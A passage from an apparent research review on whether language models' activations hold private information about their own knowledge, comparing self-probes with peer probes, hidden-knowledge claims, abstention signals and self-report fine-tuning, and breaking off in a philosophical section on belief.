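The experiments used three instruction-tuned models of similar size: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each model answered questions from five datasets. Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA test factual recall. HotpotQA questions normally come with supporting documents, but the models had to answer from memory. MATH and GSM1K contain mathematics problems, for which the models could write up to 2,048 tokens of working.

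Ashuach and colleagues saved the activations at the last token of each question, in every fifth layer, and trained logistic regression probes to predict whether a target model would answer correctly. Self-probes used the target's own activations, while peer probes used another model's, such as Gemma's activations to predict Llama's successes. The labels always came from the target. The researchers also trained embedding probes on the output of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an embedding model that does not answer questions.

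These probes read only the question, which matters because an outside model can check a finished answer against its own knowledge. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports that probes on one model detected invented content in another model's text almost as well as in their own model's text, usually within 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC. In *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), the small model SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters) was at least as useful as Mistral 7B itself for locating where Mistral's text started to go wrong. Neither result shows whether Mistral's activations contain anything private before it answers.

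On the full test sets, self-probes had no general advantage. In mathematics, peer and embedding probes did as well as self-probes. On factual questions, self-probes were slightly better than embedding probes, but for Llama and Qwen the best peer probe was just as good. Only Gemma's self-probe beat the peer probes. Gemma's activations were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other models' answers, so its lead probably comes from representing questions better in general.

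### How agreement between models can hide a private signal

This may be because the models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. Any two were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of the factual questions and 75 percent of the mathematics problems. A peer probe can therefore predict the target's success well by detecting whether the peer itself will succeed. Even if every model had a private trace of its own recall, the peer's trace would be a good substitute for the target's.

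Suppose the target and the peer each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly. Both are right on 40 and wrong on another 40. Of the remaining 20, each gets 10 right that the other gets wrong. The table compares three ideal predictors of the target's answers. The third identifies the questions both models get right and those both get wrong, but can't rank the remaining 20.

| What the predictor knows | AUROC, all 100 questions | AUROC, the 20 disagreements |
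|---|---|---|
| The target's results | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The peer's results | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Shared difficulty only | 0.98 | 0.50 |

Predicting that the target will do whatever the peer does is right 80 percent of the time overall but always wrong when the two models disagree. In the last row, perfect knowledge of shared difficulty already gives an AUROC of 0.98 on the full test set, so private information could add at most 0.02.

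### Testing only where two models differ

Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the probes only on questions that only one of the two models answered correctly. They trained the probes on all the questions, because a probe trained only on disagreements could have learned to work out the peer's result and predict the opposite.

On these questions, the self-probes beat the peer probes for all three models on all three factual datasets, and each difference was statistically significant. Small non-linear probes gave the same result. Ashuach and colleagues put the advantage at about 5 percent, but this is not five points of accuracy or AUROC. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the self-probe covers:

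share of the gap closed = (self − best peer) / (1 − best peer)

The raw differences are smaller. This table comes from a second analysis, which added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, as both a target and a peer. Each cell gives the self-probe's AUROC minus the best peer's, averaged over layers, first for all questions and then for the disagreements.

| Target | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
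| Gemma-2-9B | +0.017 / +0.023 | +0.018 / +0.034 | +0.021 / +0.025 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.002 / +0.032 | 0.000 / +0.018 | −0.012 / +0.020 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.005 / +0.016 | −0.010 / +0.015 | −0.007 / +0.015 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.014 / 0.000 | −0.010 / +0.022 | −0.006 / +0.015 |

With the stronger peer included, seven of the nine differences for the original three models remained significant. Qwen-3-32B had a significant advantage on TriviaQA and HotpotQA but not on Mintaka. At the best layer, the differences for the original three models were larger, ranging from 0.030 to 0.081.

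The raw difference and the percentage together also give the probes' approximate AUROCs. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the self-probe's lead of 0.034 closed 6.8 percent of the gap between the peer probe's AUROC and a perfect score of 1. The peer probe's AUROC must therefore have been about 1 − 0.034/0.068 = 0.50, and the self-probe's about 0.53. For the original three models, the same calculation gives 0.48 to 0.56 for the best peer probes and 0.50 to 0.57 for the self-probes. So even a probe that uses a model's own activations barely predicts which of these questions the model will get right.

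The advantage was close to zero in the early layers, became reliably positive around layers 10 to 15, and then grew. This fits the idea that the private signal comes from memory retrieval, since Cheang and colleagues found that the middle layers move information about a person from the name to the end of the prompt.

Much of what the self-probes detect seems to be familiarity with names and topics. Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a sentence that listed only its names and nouns, ran it through the target, and trained new probes to predict the answers to the original questions. These probes kept 54 percent of the original probes' improvement over chance on Mintaka, 75 percent on TriviaQA and 74 percent on HotpotQA. Familiarity can still be private to one model, because two models may have been trained on text about different people.

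Self-probes had no such advantage in mathematics. On the MATH problems where models disagreed, all four self-probes scored 0.004 to 0.011 below the best peer probe. On GSM1K, peer probes did better at most depths, but each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems. With so few problems, chance alone typically moves an AUROC by 0.04 or 0.05.

### How much of the gap the test could produce

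The disagreement test is intended to remove the advantage peer probes get from information about whether the peer will succeed, but it also turns that information into a disadvantage. In the example above, a predictor given the peer's results has an AUROC of 0, compared with 0.5 for a predictor given only the difficulty of the questions.

This could explain the whole gap for any one target. Suppose Llama's activations contain only information about shared difficulty, so its self-probe scores 0.50 on the disagreements. Gemma's activations contain the same information and a weak signal of Gemma's own recall. The peer probe learns to use this signal because the two models usually agree, so the signal helps predict Llama's answers in training. On the disagreements, it shifts the probe's predictions in the wrong direction. If this lowers the peer probe's AUROC to 0.48, Llama's self-probe leads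 by 0.02, about the size of the real differences, even though Llama has no private signal.

But the penalty can't arise unless the peer has a private signal. When Gemma is the target instead, that same signal gives its self-probe a real advantage. A gap in both directions therefore shows that at least one of the two models has private information, but not which one. Since all three original models beat their best peer, at least two of them probably have some. This is still evidence of privileged access, but it doesn't show that every model has it, and the size of the gap overstates how much the target's own activations add.

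The mathematics result rules out the simplest version of this objection, that selecting disagreements always handicaps peer probes. If it did, the handicap should also appear on MATH, where each pair of models disagreed on more than 2,500 problems. It doesn't, so selecting disagreements can't produce the gap alone. The handicap may still contribute to the gap on factual questions, though. On MATH, the probes read the activations before the model has written any working, when there may be no trace of whether it will succeed. If the peer's activations hold no such trace, selecting disagreements wouldn't handicap the peer probe. The pattern across layers doesn't rule out a handicap on factual questions either, because a peer's trace of retrieval should appear at about the same depth as the target's.

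In an appendix, Ashuach and colleagues consider a different objection, that the disagreements are harder questions on which self-probes happen to hold up better. They reply that harder questions should hurt both kinds of probe equally, whereas peer probes get substantially worse and self-probes keep an advantage. But the penalty could explain this pattern, since it would hurt only the peer probes. The contrast is also small. On TriviaQA, Gemma's self-probe fell from about 0.75 on all questions to 0.53 on the disagreements, and the best peer probe fell from about 0.73 to 0.50.

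The embedding model could be a useful control because it gives no answers, so a probe on it can't be penalized for predicting the model's own successes. If an embedding probe for Llama matched Llama's self-probe on the questions where Llama and Gemma differ, the self-probe's lead over Gemma would mostly be due to the penalty. If the embedding probe scored clearly lower, Llama's activations would contain information that is not in the question, or at least that the embedding model fails to represent.

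Another solution is to test on equal numbers of agreements and disagreements. In the example, this set keeps the 20 disagreements and adds 10 questions that both models get right and 10 that both get wrong. The peer then succeeds on half of the questions the target gets right and half of those it gets wrong, so the peer's results don't help predict the target's. A predictor that uses only the shared difficulty scores 0.875 on this set, which leaves more room for private information than the full test set does.

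### Comparing two models on the same question

Researchers can also avoid the penalty by giving each model its own score and checking which score better fits the outcome. Difficulty that affects both models equally then cancels out.

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes*, made such a comparison. Their models draw a box around the object that a phrase describes. Before a model writes the box's coordinates, they use a linear map to estimate a rough box from its activations. The score is the mismatch between this box and the one the model writes. When one model was right and another had boxed the wrong object, the score identified which model had erred 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They did this analysis after seeing the data, and they conclude that the signal is mostly about the item,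 with a smaller part specific to the model.

The evidence is more negative for what models say about themselves. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer each question. They checked whether the more confident model in each pair was also more successful. On general knowledge questions, the average correlation was only 0.037, and it vanished among models of similar overall accuracy. A correlation remained in mathematics, but mainly because some models solved the problem before stating their confidence. The study measured only stated confidence, so a model might still have a private signal in its activations that it doesn't express.

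### Probes for a model's visual weaknesses

A model might also have private information about whole kinds of task rather than single questions. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) studied models that answer questions about images, and separated each model's particular weaknesses from the difficulty that all models share. For example, GLM-4.6V-Flash was relatively strong at reading text in images, with 81 percent accuracy against an average of 72 for the other open models, but relatively weak at visual mathematics, where it scored 52 percent against their 57.

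To measure whether a predictor tracks such differences, they proceeded as follows:

1. Fit a line that predicts the model's accuracy on each kind of task from the other models' average accuracy. The distances from this line are the model's particular strengths and weaknesses.
2. Fit another line that predicts the predictor's scores from the same averages, and take the distances from that line.
3. Correlate the two sets of distances.

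This partial correlation is zero for a predictor that follows only shared difficulty. Kim and Moon used it to test linear probes on three models. The probes read the activations at the end of a prompt that described a kind of task, gave example questions, and asked how accurate the model would be. From these activations, the probes predicted the model's accuracy on kinds of task absent from their training data. In a second test, they predicted its accuracy under image conditions such as blur or low resolution.

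| Model whose accuracy is predicted | Tasks, own activations | Tasks, other two models' | Conditions, own activations | Conditions, other two models' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.38 | −0.03, −0.27 | +0.22 | +0.11, +0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.24 | 0.00, −0.33 | −0.11 | 0.00, −0.15 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | +0.22 | −0.13, +0.19 | +0.44 | +0.35, +0.33 |

For kinds of task, no self-probe scored reliably above zero. The only self-probe that clearly succeeded was GLM-4.6V-Flash's under image conditions, but the other two models' activations predicted that model's weaknesses almost as well. Its own activations had an advantage of only 0.09 (95 percent interval from −0.11 to 0.28).

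Each of these probes trained on only about 23 kinds of task or 70 image conditions, while most of Ashuach and colleagues' probes trained on thousands of questions. Kim and Moon therefore conclude only that they found no private information, not that none exists. Their result also doesn't contradict the finding on factual questions. A model that has seen only a task description and a few examples hasn't yet tried to answer the test questions, so there is no retrieval for a probe to detect.

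Information specific to the model did appear once it started answering. For each kind of task, Kim and Moon took five questions and averaged the probability that the model assigned to its own answers. Across 26 open models, the partial correlation between this measure and accuracy averaged 0.26 and was positive for 23 of them. When they used other models' answer probabilities on the same questions, the correlation averaged −0.01. With all the questions, the correlation for the model's own probabilities rose to 0.36. This shows that models have particular weaknesses that show up in their own processing but not in other models'. Because answer probability is an output, it isn't evidence of a private signal in activations before the answer.

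### Models that differ only in what they have learned

A self-probe could also outperform peer probes just because Llama, Qwen and Gemma have different designs and training data. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) raises this problem for experiments in which models predict their own outputs. According to the summary in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the argument is that models predict each other better the more alike they are, and every model is most like itself. Song and colleagues therefore require a model to predict itself better than another model with nearly identical internal knowledge could. They found no advantage from being the same model beyond the effect of similarity.

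Experiments that train models to predict their own behavior have had mixed results. *Looking Inward* reports that models predicted their own behavior better than other models did. But in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each learned to predict the other's behavior as well as the other learned to predict its own.

For factual recall, the ideal peer would be identical to the target except for which facts it had learned. Researchers could build such a pair:

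1. Make two copies, A and B, of one pretrained model.
2. Invent several thousand people, with a birthplace, an employer and other facts for each. Teach both copies a few facts about every person, so that both recognize all the names.
3. For each remaining fact, toss one coin to decide whether A's training text will include it and another to decide for B.
4. After training, ask both copies about every remaining fact and grade their answers.
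5. Train a self-probe and a peer probe to predict A's successes, and test them on people who were not in the probes' training data.

The question alone would not indicate whether A had learned the fact, so a text classifier should score about 0.5, and a higher score would mean the experiment was flawed. If the copies reliably learn what they are taught and rarely guess the rest, they will agree on about half of the facts, and B's success will not help predict A's. B's private signal would then be no use to the peer probe, and there would be no need to select facts on which the copies disagree. If the self-probe clearly outperformed the peer probe, that would show that A's activations contain information about A's own memory. If both probes scored about 0.5, the gap in ordinary models would more likely come from familiarity with names, or from some other difference between the models.

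Most of the necessary tools exist. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) trained models on invented biographies, which let the researchers attribute correct predictions to facts the models had learned. *The Future of Facts* (2026) taught models invented facts, such as that "Hoibalbali" cures "Blue Striped Axzazari" disease, in several paraphrases and kept the test questions out of the training text.

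The same experiment could test whether the self-probe detects stored answers or correct ones. Suppose the answer key lists an invented person's birthplace as Lima, but A's training text gives it as Oslo, as often and as plainly as it gives true facts about other people, so nothing in the training marks Oslo as wrong. If the self-probe confidently predicts success on such questions, it detects that A has stored an answer, not that the answer is right.

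Facts learned in a short round of extra training may leave different traces from facts learned in pretraining, so researchers should also test the result on ordinary text. *LMEnt* (2025) provides pretrained models and a training corpus in which every mention of an entity is annotated. Researchers could use that corpus to train two models from scratch that differ only in which people are left out of their data, then compare the probes on questions about those people.

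## Whether hidden states hold more than the model says, and whether it acts on them

Some researchers claim that language models "know more than they say". They test this by comparing a model's activations with its outputs, and the typical evidence is a probe that picks the right answer to a question that the model gets wrong. But there are several ways to get an answer out of a model, and the size of the gap between the probe and the model depends a lot on which one the probe is compared with.

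### When a probe and an answer disagree

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined such disagreements in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They gave each model questions with two possible answers. A "query" picked the answer to which the model assigned the higher probability. A linear probe read the model's activations for the question together with each answer, and picked the answer it scored as more likely to be correct. For example, when asked whether Sting is a police officer, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.70, while the probe favoured "no".

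| Dataset | GPT2-XL, query | GPT2-XL, probe | GPT-J, query | GPT-J, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 61.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| SciQ (science exams) | 76.1% | 78.8% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CREAK (true or false claims) | 51.1% | 63.5% | 50.4% | 71.0% |

The probes were always more accurate than the model's answers, a kind of result that earlier work had compared to lying. Liu and colleagues found little support for that comparison on BoolQ and SciQ, where the probe was rarely confident in the right answer while the model was confident in the wrong one. In most disagreements, either the probe or the model was unsure. On these two datasets, the model was also right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. A weighted average of their predictions raised GPT-J's accuracy on SciQ to 90.5 percent, so the model's answers contained some information that the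 probe had missed.

Confident contradictions were common only on CREAK, where the queries did no better than guessing, most likely because the models couldn't handle the true-or-false format. Liu and colleagues expect a better prompt would change the result. The comparison also favoured the probe, which was trained on labelled examples, while the query was not. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on questions and answers, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, and lost by 1.7 on BoolQ. A good part of the probes' lead therefore came from their training.

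### Right answers that the model does not give

Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to choose among them. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions, including those to which the model usually gave the same wrong answer but sometimes gave the right one. They concluded that a model can encode the right answer yet keep generating a wrong one.

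Those gains look larger than they are, because the questions were grouped by how often the model answered them correctly. If the model usually gets a question wrong, nearly any other way of choosing an answer will do better than its usual one. The probe made little difference on questions that the model mostly got right.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, avoided this problem by defining knowledge in a way that applies equally to probes and outputs. They take a set of right and wrong answers to one question and give each answer a score. Then

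K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

K resembles an AUROC for a single question. An external scoring method can use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, while an internal method can also use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal method has a clearly higher average K than every external one.

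The question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", scored in four ways for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, illustrates the definition. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Answer | Right? | Probability | Probability, adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
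| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 = 0.375 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 5/8 = 0.625 | 8/8 = 1 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. By plain probability, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none of them, so K is 3/8. The length adjustment averages over tokens so that longer answers aren't penalized, but here it gives a worse result. P(True) is the probability that the model replies "True" when a separate prompt shows it the question with one proposed answer and asks whether that answer is correct. By this measure, "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group" for the highest score, and ties don't count toward K.

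The probe's K is 2.7 times as high as the output's if we measure the output by the probability of each answer, but only 1.6 times as high if we use the model's verdict when prompted to check the answer. Some other prompt might close the gap completely. The definition requires the probe to beat every external method, but an experiment can test only some of them.

A K of 1 means only that the probe ranked the answers in the right order. All six of its scores are below 0.5, so if it had to accept or reject each answer, it would reject "Volvo Buses" along with the rest.

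The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct each produced about 1,000 answers per question, and another language model graded them. For the 64 percent of questions where the model never produced the right answer, Gekhman and colleagues added it. The probe's K was higher than that of all three output methods for every model and type of question. It was on average 40 percent higher than that of the best output method, which was always P(True), ranging from 14 percent higher in Llama to 57 percent in Gemma. Llama's probe had a much bigger lead over the two kinds of answer probability.

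For 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts. Answer probability can't explain this, because the model gave these answers very low probabilities. But the probe might have learned to prefer well-formed or well-known names in general. Its training examples of right answers were the model's first choices, while the wrong answers came from high-temperature sampling, which produces more random text. Scoring the same candidates after a question about a different book or product would test this. If the original right answer still came first, the probe would not be using the fact.

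The hidden knowledge is hard to use to improve a model's answers. Letting the probe choose among 1,000 sampled answers raised average accuracy from 21.2 percent to 23.7 percent, while choosing the most probable answer gave 22.3 percent. The probe's choices would have been 32.0 percent accurate if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

### Stored facts and good estimates

The gap is also large for some economic statistics. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, gave language models unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". They compared the number the language model wrote with the prediction of a linear model trained on its activations at the last token. To prevent the linear model from relying on neighbouring counties, they tested it on US states absent from its training data.

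For well-known statistics like population, Llama 3 8B's written answers were at least as good as the linear model's estimates, and Llama gave the exact population of many large counties. For rarer statistics, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue, the linear model did much better, and Llama's written answers clustered on a few values. Across US counties and listed companies, the rank correlation with the true values was about 16 points higher, on average, for the linear model's estimates than for the written answers, with both the 8B and the 70B Llama. The linear model also did better than the written answers of QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers.

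These results show that activations contain useful economic information, but not that the model has stored the mortgage figures. Suppose a model represents only whether a county is rich or poor and urban or rural. A few dozen labelled examples would be enough to show how wealth and urbanisation relate to overdue mortgages, and a linear model could then estimate the rate for a county whose figure never appeared in the training text. Part of the knowledge would then come from the labels. Buckmann and colleagues describe the information as a general understanding that can inform an estimate. They also improved the estimates without any true values for the target statistic, using labels for other statistics and the language model's own written answers as noisy labels. This makes it less likely that the labels alone explain the results, but the method still produces estimates.

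This is why Gekhman and colleagues chose questions with one definite answer that is hard to guess. A spouse's name, for example, is harder to work out from general knowledge than a mortgage rate.

### Stronger output baselines

A researcher can read a model's choice on a multiple-choice test from its outputs in two ways. Cloze scoring leaves the options out of the prompt and compares how probable the text of each answer is after the question. Lettered scoring includes the options, labelled A to D, and compares the probabilities of the letters. Cloze scoring can mark down a right answer just because it is oddly worded, and it doesn't let the model compare the options.

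In Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, Armstrong and colleagues' correctness direction generally picked the right answer more often than cloze scoring did. Weaknesses in cloze scoring may explain part of the difference, and the comparison doesn't show that the direction would also beat lettered scoring.

The direction also generally did better on TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions. If models have hidden knowledge, it would likely show up on these questions, because people often repeat the wrong answers and training a model to predict text can make it assign them high probability. However, many right answers in TruthfulQA debunk something, and a direction fitted to labelled answers could pick up that style. A classifier trained only on the wording of the answers would show how much of the improvement style could explain.

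*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* asks how much activations add once a detector already has everything else. The study combined five sources of information: the answer, its length and format, the text of the response, token probabilities together with agreement between repeated samples, and the prompt. It then added a score from the activations. Both tasks were about cybersecurity. In one, the model had to recall the official identifier of a weakness or attack technique, and the response was wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist. The other was multiple choice. These are the AUROCs for detecting errors:

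| Model and task | Everything but activations | Activations alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

The probe on activations scored highest on the task where the activations added the least information. For Qwen, a classifier that saw only the identifiers reached an AUROC of 0.983, above the probe's otherwise impressive 0.944, because it had learned from the labels which identifiers exist.

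On multiple choice, the gain depended on how much of the output the baseline included. The first version of the baseline contained only the text of the chosen option, but Llama tended to explain its choice. Adding the full response raised Llama's baseline to 0.769 and cut its gain from 0.060 to 0.039. Qwen usually replied with just a letter, so its gain hardly changed.

This baseline is much broader than the one in Gekhman and colleagues' definition. A classifier that has learned which identifiers exist has information that the model may never have expressed, or even had. A small gain therefore means that reading activations would help an error detector little, but it doesn't mean that the model's outputs express everything its activations contain. To test whether they do, researchers should give the output side only what the model produces, including its verdict when asked to check an answer,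 and fit both sides with the same number of labelled examples. Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment came close to this, and the outputs mostly did better.

### Facts that depend on the question

When a probe finds a fact that a model's answer lacks, the model might still state that fact if asked differently. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) looked for such facts without using activations, so it could test proprietary models. It used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model "encodes" a fact if, given the passage leading up to a name or date, it can supply that name or date, either by continuing the text or by answering a question. It "knows" the fact if it also correctly answers four questions without the passage, two in the usual direction and two in reverse. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played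 its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but failed to recall 25 to 33 percent without reasoning first. With reasoning, the models tested recalled 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall without it. Models were worse at answering reverse questions than direct ones, but no worse at recognising the right answer when given several options.

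Some of this gap comes from the definitions. To encode a fact, a model must pass at least one of two tests, and to know it, the model must pass all four. If a model passed each test 90 percent of the time and the results were independent, it would encode 99 percent of the facts and know only 66 percent. Real results are not independent, so the effect is smaller, but it goes in the same direction.

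Calderon and colleagues suggest that the "hidden knowledge" found by probes may consist of facts like these, which the model could recall with the right prompt. If so, a probe that beats one prompt shows that the fact is hard to recall from that prompt. Showing that the model can't express the fact would require testing many prompts, and ideally giving the model time to reason. The probing experiments on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters used one wording per question and no reasoning.

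### Information that does not lead to abstaining

A model could also act on a signal about its own knowledge by declining to answer. Ferrando and colleagues' steering experiments suggest that a signal for unfamiliar names affects refusals in Gemma 2. In other cases, information that a probe can read easily has little visible effect on the model's behavior.

The SelfAware dataset contains 3,369 questions, about a third of which have no definite answer because they are subjective, hypothetical, contradictory or about the future. At layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a linear probe separates these from ordinary factual questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4 percent (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds). But the model declined to answer only 24.4 percent of the unanswerable questions. On average, the probe gave higher "unanswerable" scores to the ones the model answered than to the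 ones it declined.

The 97.4 and 24.4 figures measure different things. Questions about the meaning of life are worded differently from trivia questions, so a classifier without access to the activations might separate them just as well. Abstaining isn't always the best response to questions about the meaning of life, since a thoughtful discussion is a good reply to a subjective question. A small language model produced the labels, which were checked by hand for only 15 responses.

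More puzzlingly, the model abstained on 641 of the 2,337 answerable questions (27 percent), slightly more often than on the unanswerable ones. It probably didn't know the answers to some of these, so abstaining on them was sensible. A probe for answerability doesn't measure what the model knows, because a question can have an answer that the model doesn't know. But the result does show that a property can be almost perfectly readable in a model's activations and have little to do with when the model abstains.

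In Kazei's experiments, all 147 questions that Qwen3-1.7B refused were about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of them mentioned a year. The model never refused a question about an obscure earlier fact, although it got about two thirds of those wrong. The dates seem to have triggered the refusals, rather than any sign that the model had failed to recall the answer.

Kazei also pushed activations away from the refusal direction. Most refusals turned into wrong answers, while correct answers stayed correct. Starting the model's response with the opening words of a refusal produced refusals as effectively as changing its activations did. The direction therefore seems not to affect the model's recall of facts.

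### Training a model to report what it knows

A model might fail to report on its knowledge because nothing in its training rewarded it for doing so. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tested this by asking each trivia question twice in separate conversations. One prompt asked for the answer, and the other asked whether the model knew it. They measured how well the second reply predicted whether the first was correct:

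d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the model outputs "yes" for questions it answers correctly, and the false alarm rate is how often it outputs "yes" for questions it answers incorrectly. Φ⁻¹ converts each rate into a position on a standard bell curve. The value of d′ is 0 whenever the two rates are equal.

Agreement between the two replies can be misleading on its own. Gemini 3 Flash's replies agreed 90.7 percent of the time, more often than those of GPT 5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. But it answered 92.7 percent of the questions correctly, so always saying "yes" would have given it a higher agreement rate. Its d′ was 0.68, lower than GPT 5.2's 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0.95.

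Park and colleagues then fine-tuned smaller models with an evolution strategy:

1. Make many copies of the model and add a little random noise to the weights of each.
2. Ask every copy both versions of each question.
3. Give one point for a correct answer and one point if the "yes" or "no" matches the result.
4. Move the original weights towards those of the copies that scored best, and repeat.

The point for correctness is there because a model rewarded only for matching could answer everything wrongly and always say "no".

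| Model | d′ before | d′ after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Gemma3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Llama3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 |

Before training, Qwen2.5 3B said "yes" for about 23 percent of the questions it got right and 15 percent of those it got wrong. After training, it said "yes" for about 71 percent of those it got right and 31 percent of those it got wrong. Its accuracy also rose from 36 to 51 percent, so the training changed more than its self-reports.

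The improvement is large, but it could have come from learning which trivia questions are hard. If the usual bell-curve assumptions hold, a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' text classifiers, given only the question, reached 0.76 to 0.90 when predicting other models' success on trivia. The models and questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a predictor with no access to the model could reach a d′ of 1.

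Park and colleagues tried to rule this out with invented facts. They taught a model facts from a fictional dataset, trained its self-reports on ordinary trivia, and found that its reports about the fictional facts improved too. Familiarity with real-world topics can't explain that improvement. The result fits the view that training can link an existing signal about stored facts to what the model says, although the same training might have created the signal. Running correctness probes before and after the self-report training would help distinguish these possibilities. If the probes were already accurate and only the reports improved, the information was already there and the model had not been using it in its replies.

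The untrained models' outputs already contained some information about which answers were right. In Qwen2.5 3B, the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.60, even though the model's actual replies were nearly uninformative. This signal is weak, much like the stated confidence Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues measured.

### How often leading models guess

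Recent models differ widely in how often they guess instead of abstaining. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of difficult factual questions called AA-Omniscience:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + abstentions)

The firm calls this the "hallucination rate".

A model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of 0, so a low rate doesn't show that a model is good at telling what it knows. A model with a higher rate can also make fewer mistakes. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other 10, while a second gets 60 right and 20 wrong and declines 20. The first has a guessing rate of 100 percent and the second 50 percent, but the second makes twice as many errors.

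A change in the guessing rate is more informative when considered with accuracy. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had a guessing rate of 51 percent, down from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. If Astra had started declining questions at random, it would have declined many that it could answer, and its accuracy would have fallen unless it had also learned more facts. Astra therefore probably declined mostly questions it would have got wrong. It could have done this by using a signal of its own recall, by recognising kinds of question that are usually hard, or by following a stricter policy on when to answer. These explanations can't be distinguished by the guessing rate.

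## When a readable signal counts as self-knowledge

A correctness probe may show only that a model's activations track whether it will answer correctly, just as a thermometer tracks the temperature without knowing how warm the room is. Philosophers have proposed conditions for when an internal state counts as a belief, and further conditions for when a state is about the system that has it.

### What makes a state a belief

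Some sceptics think that language models can't have beliefs. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan compares the models to an encyclopedia. People who say that Wikipedia knows Burundi is south of Rwanda don't mean it literally. On this view, a bare language model also stores knowledge without judging anything to be true, because it only predicts sequences of words.

Levinstein and Herrmann reject the argument that language models can't track the truth because they are trained to predict text. They reply that it confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, and humans came to track the truth in many areas as a by-product. A model could similarly track the truth because doing so helps it predict text, though whether any model does is an empirical question.

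An accurate probe doesn't show that a model believes what the probe reads out. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. You could forecast prices well by reversing his tips, but your forecasts wouldn't be his beliefs, since he invests based on his own predictions. A probe can likewise turn information in a model's activations into judgements that the model never makes. They therefore borrow three conditions from Harding (2023). A state that represents a property must carry information about it, the system must use the state in its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. The reversed tips carry information about prices but fail the second condition, because the uncle doesn't use them when he invests.

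Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, developed this into four conditions for a belief-like state, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the state is mostly right about things the model should know.
- **Coherence:** it gives consistent verdicts on a statement, its negation, its paraphrases, and its combinations with other statements.
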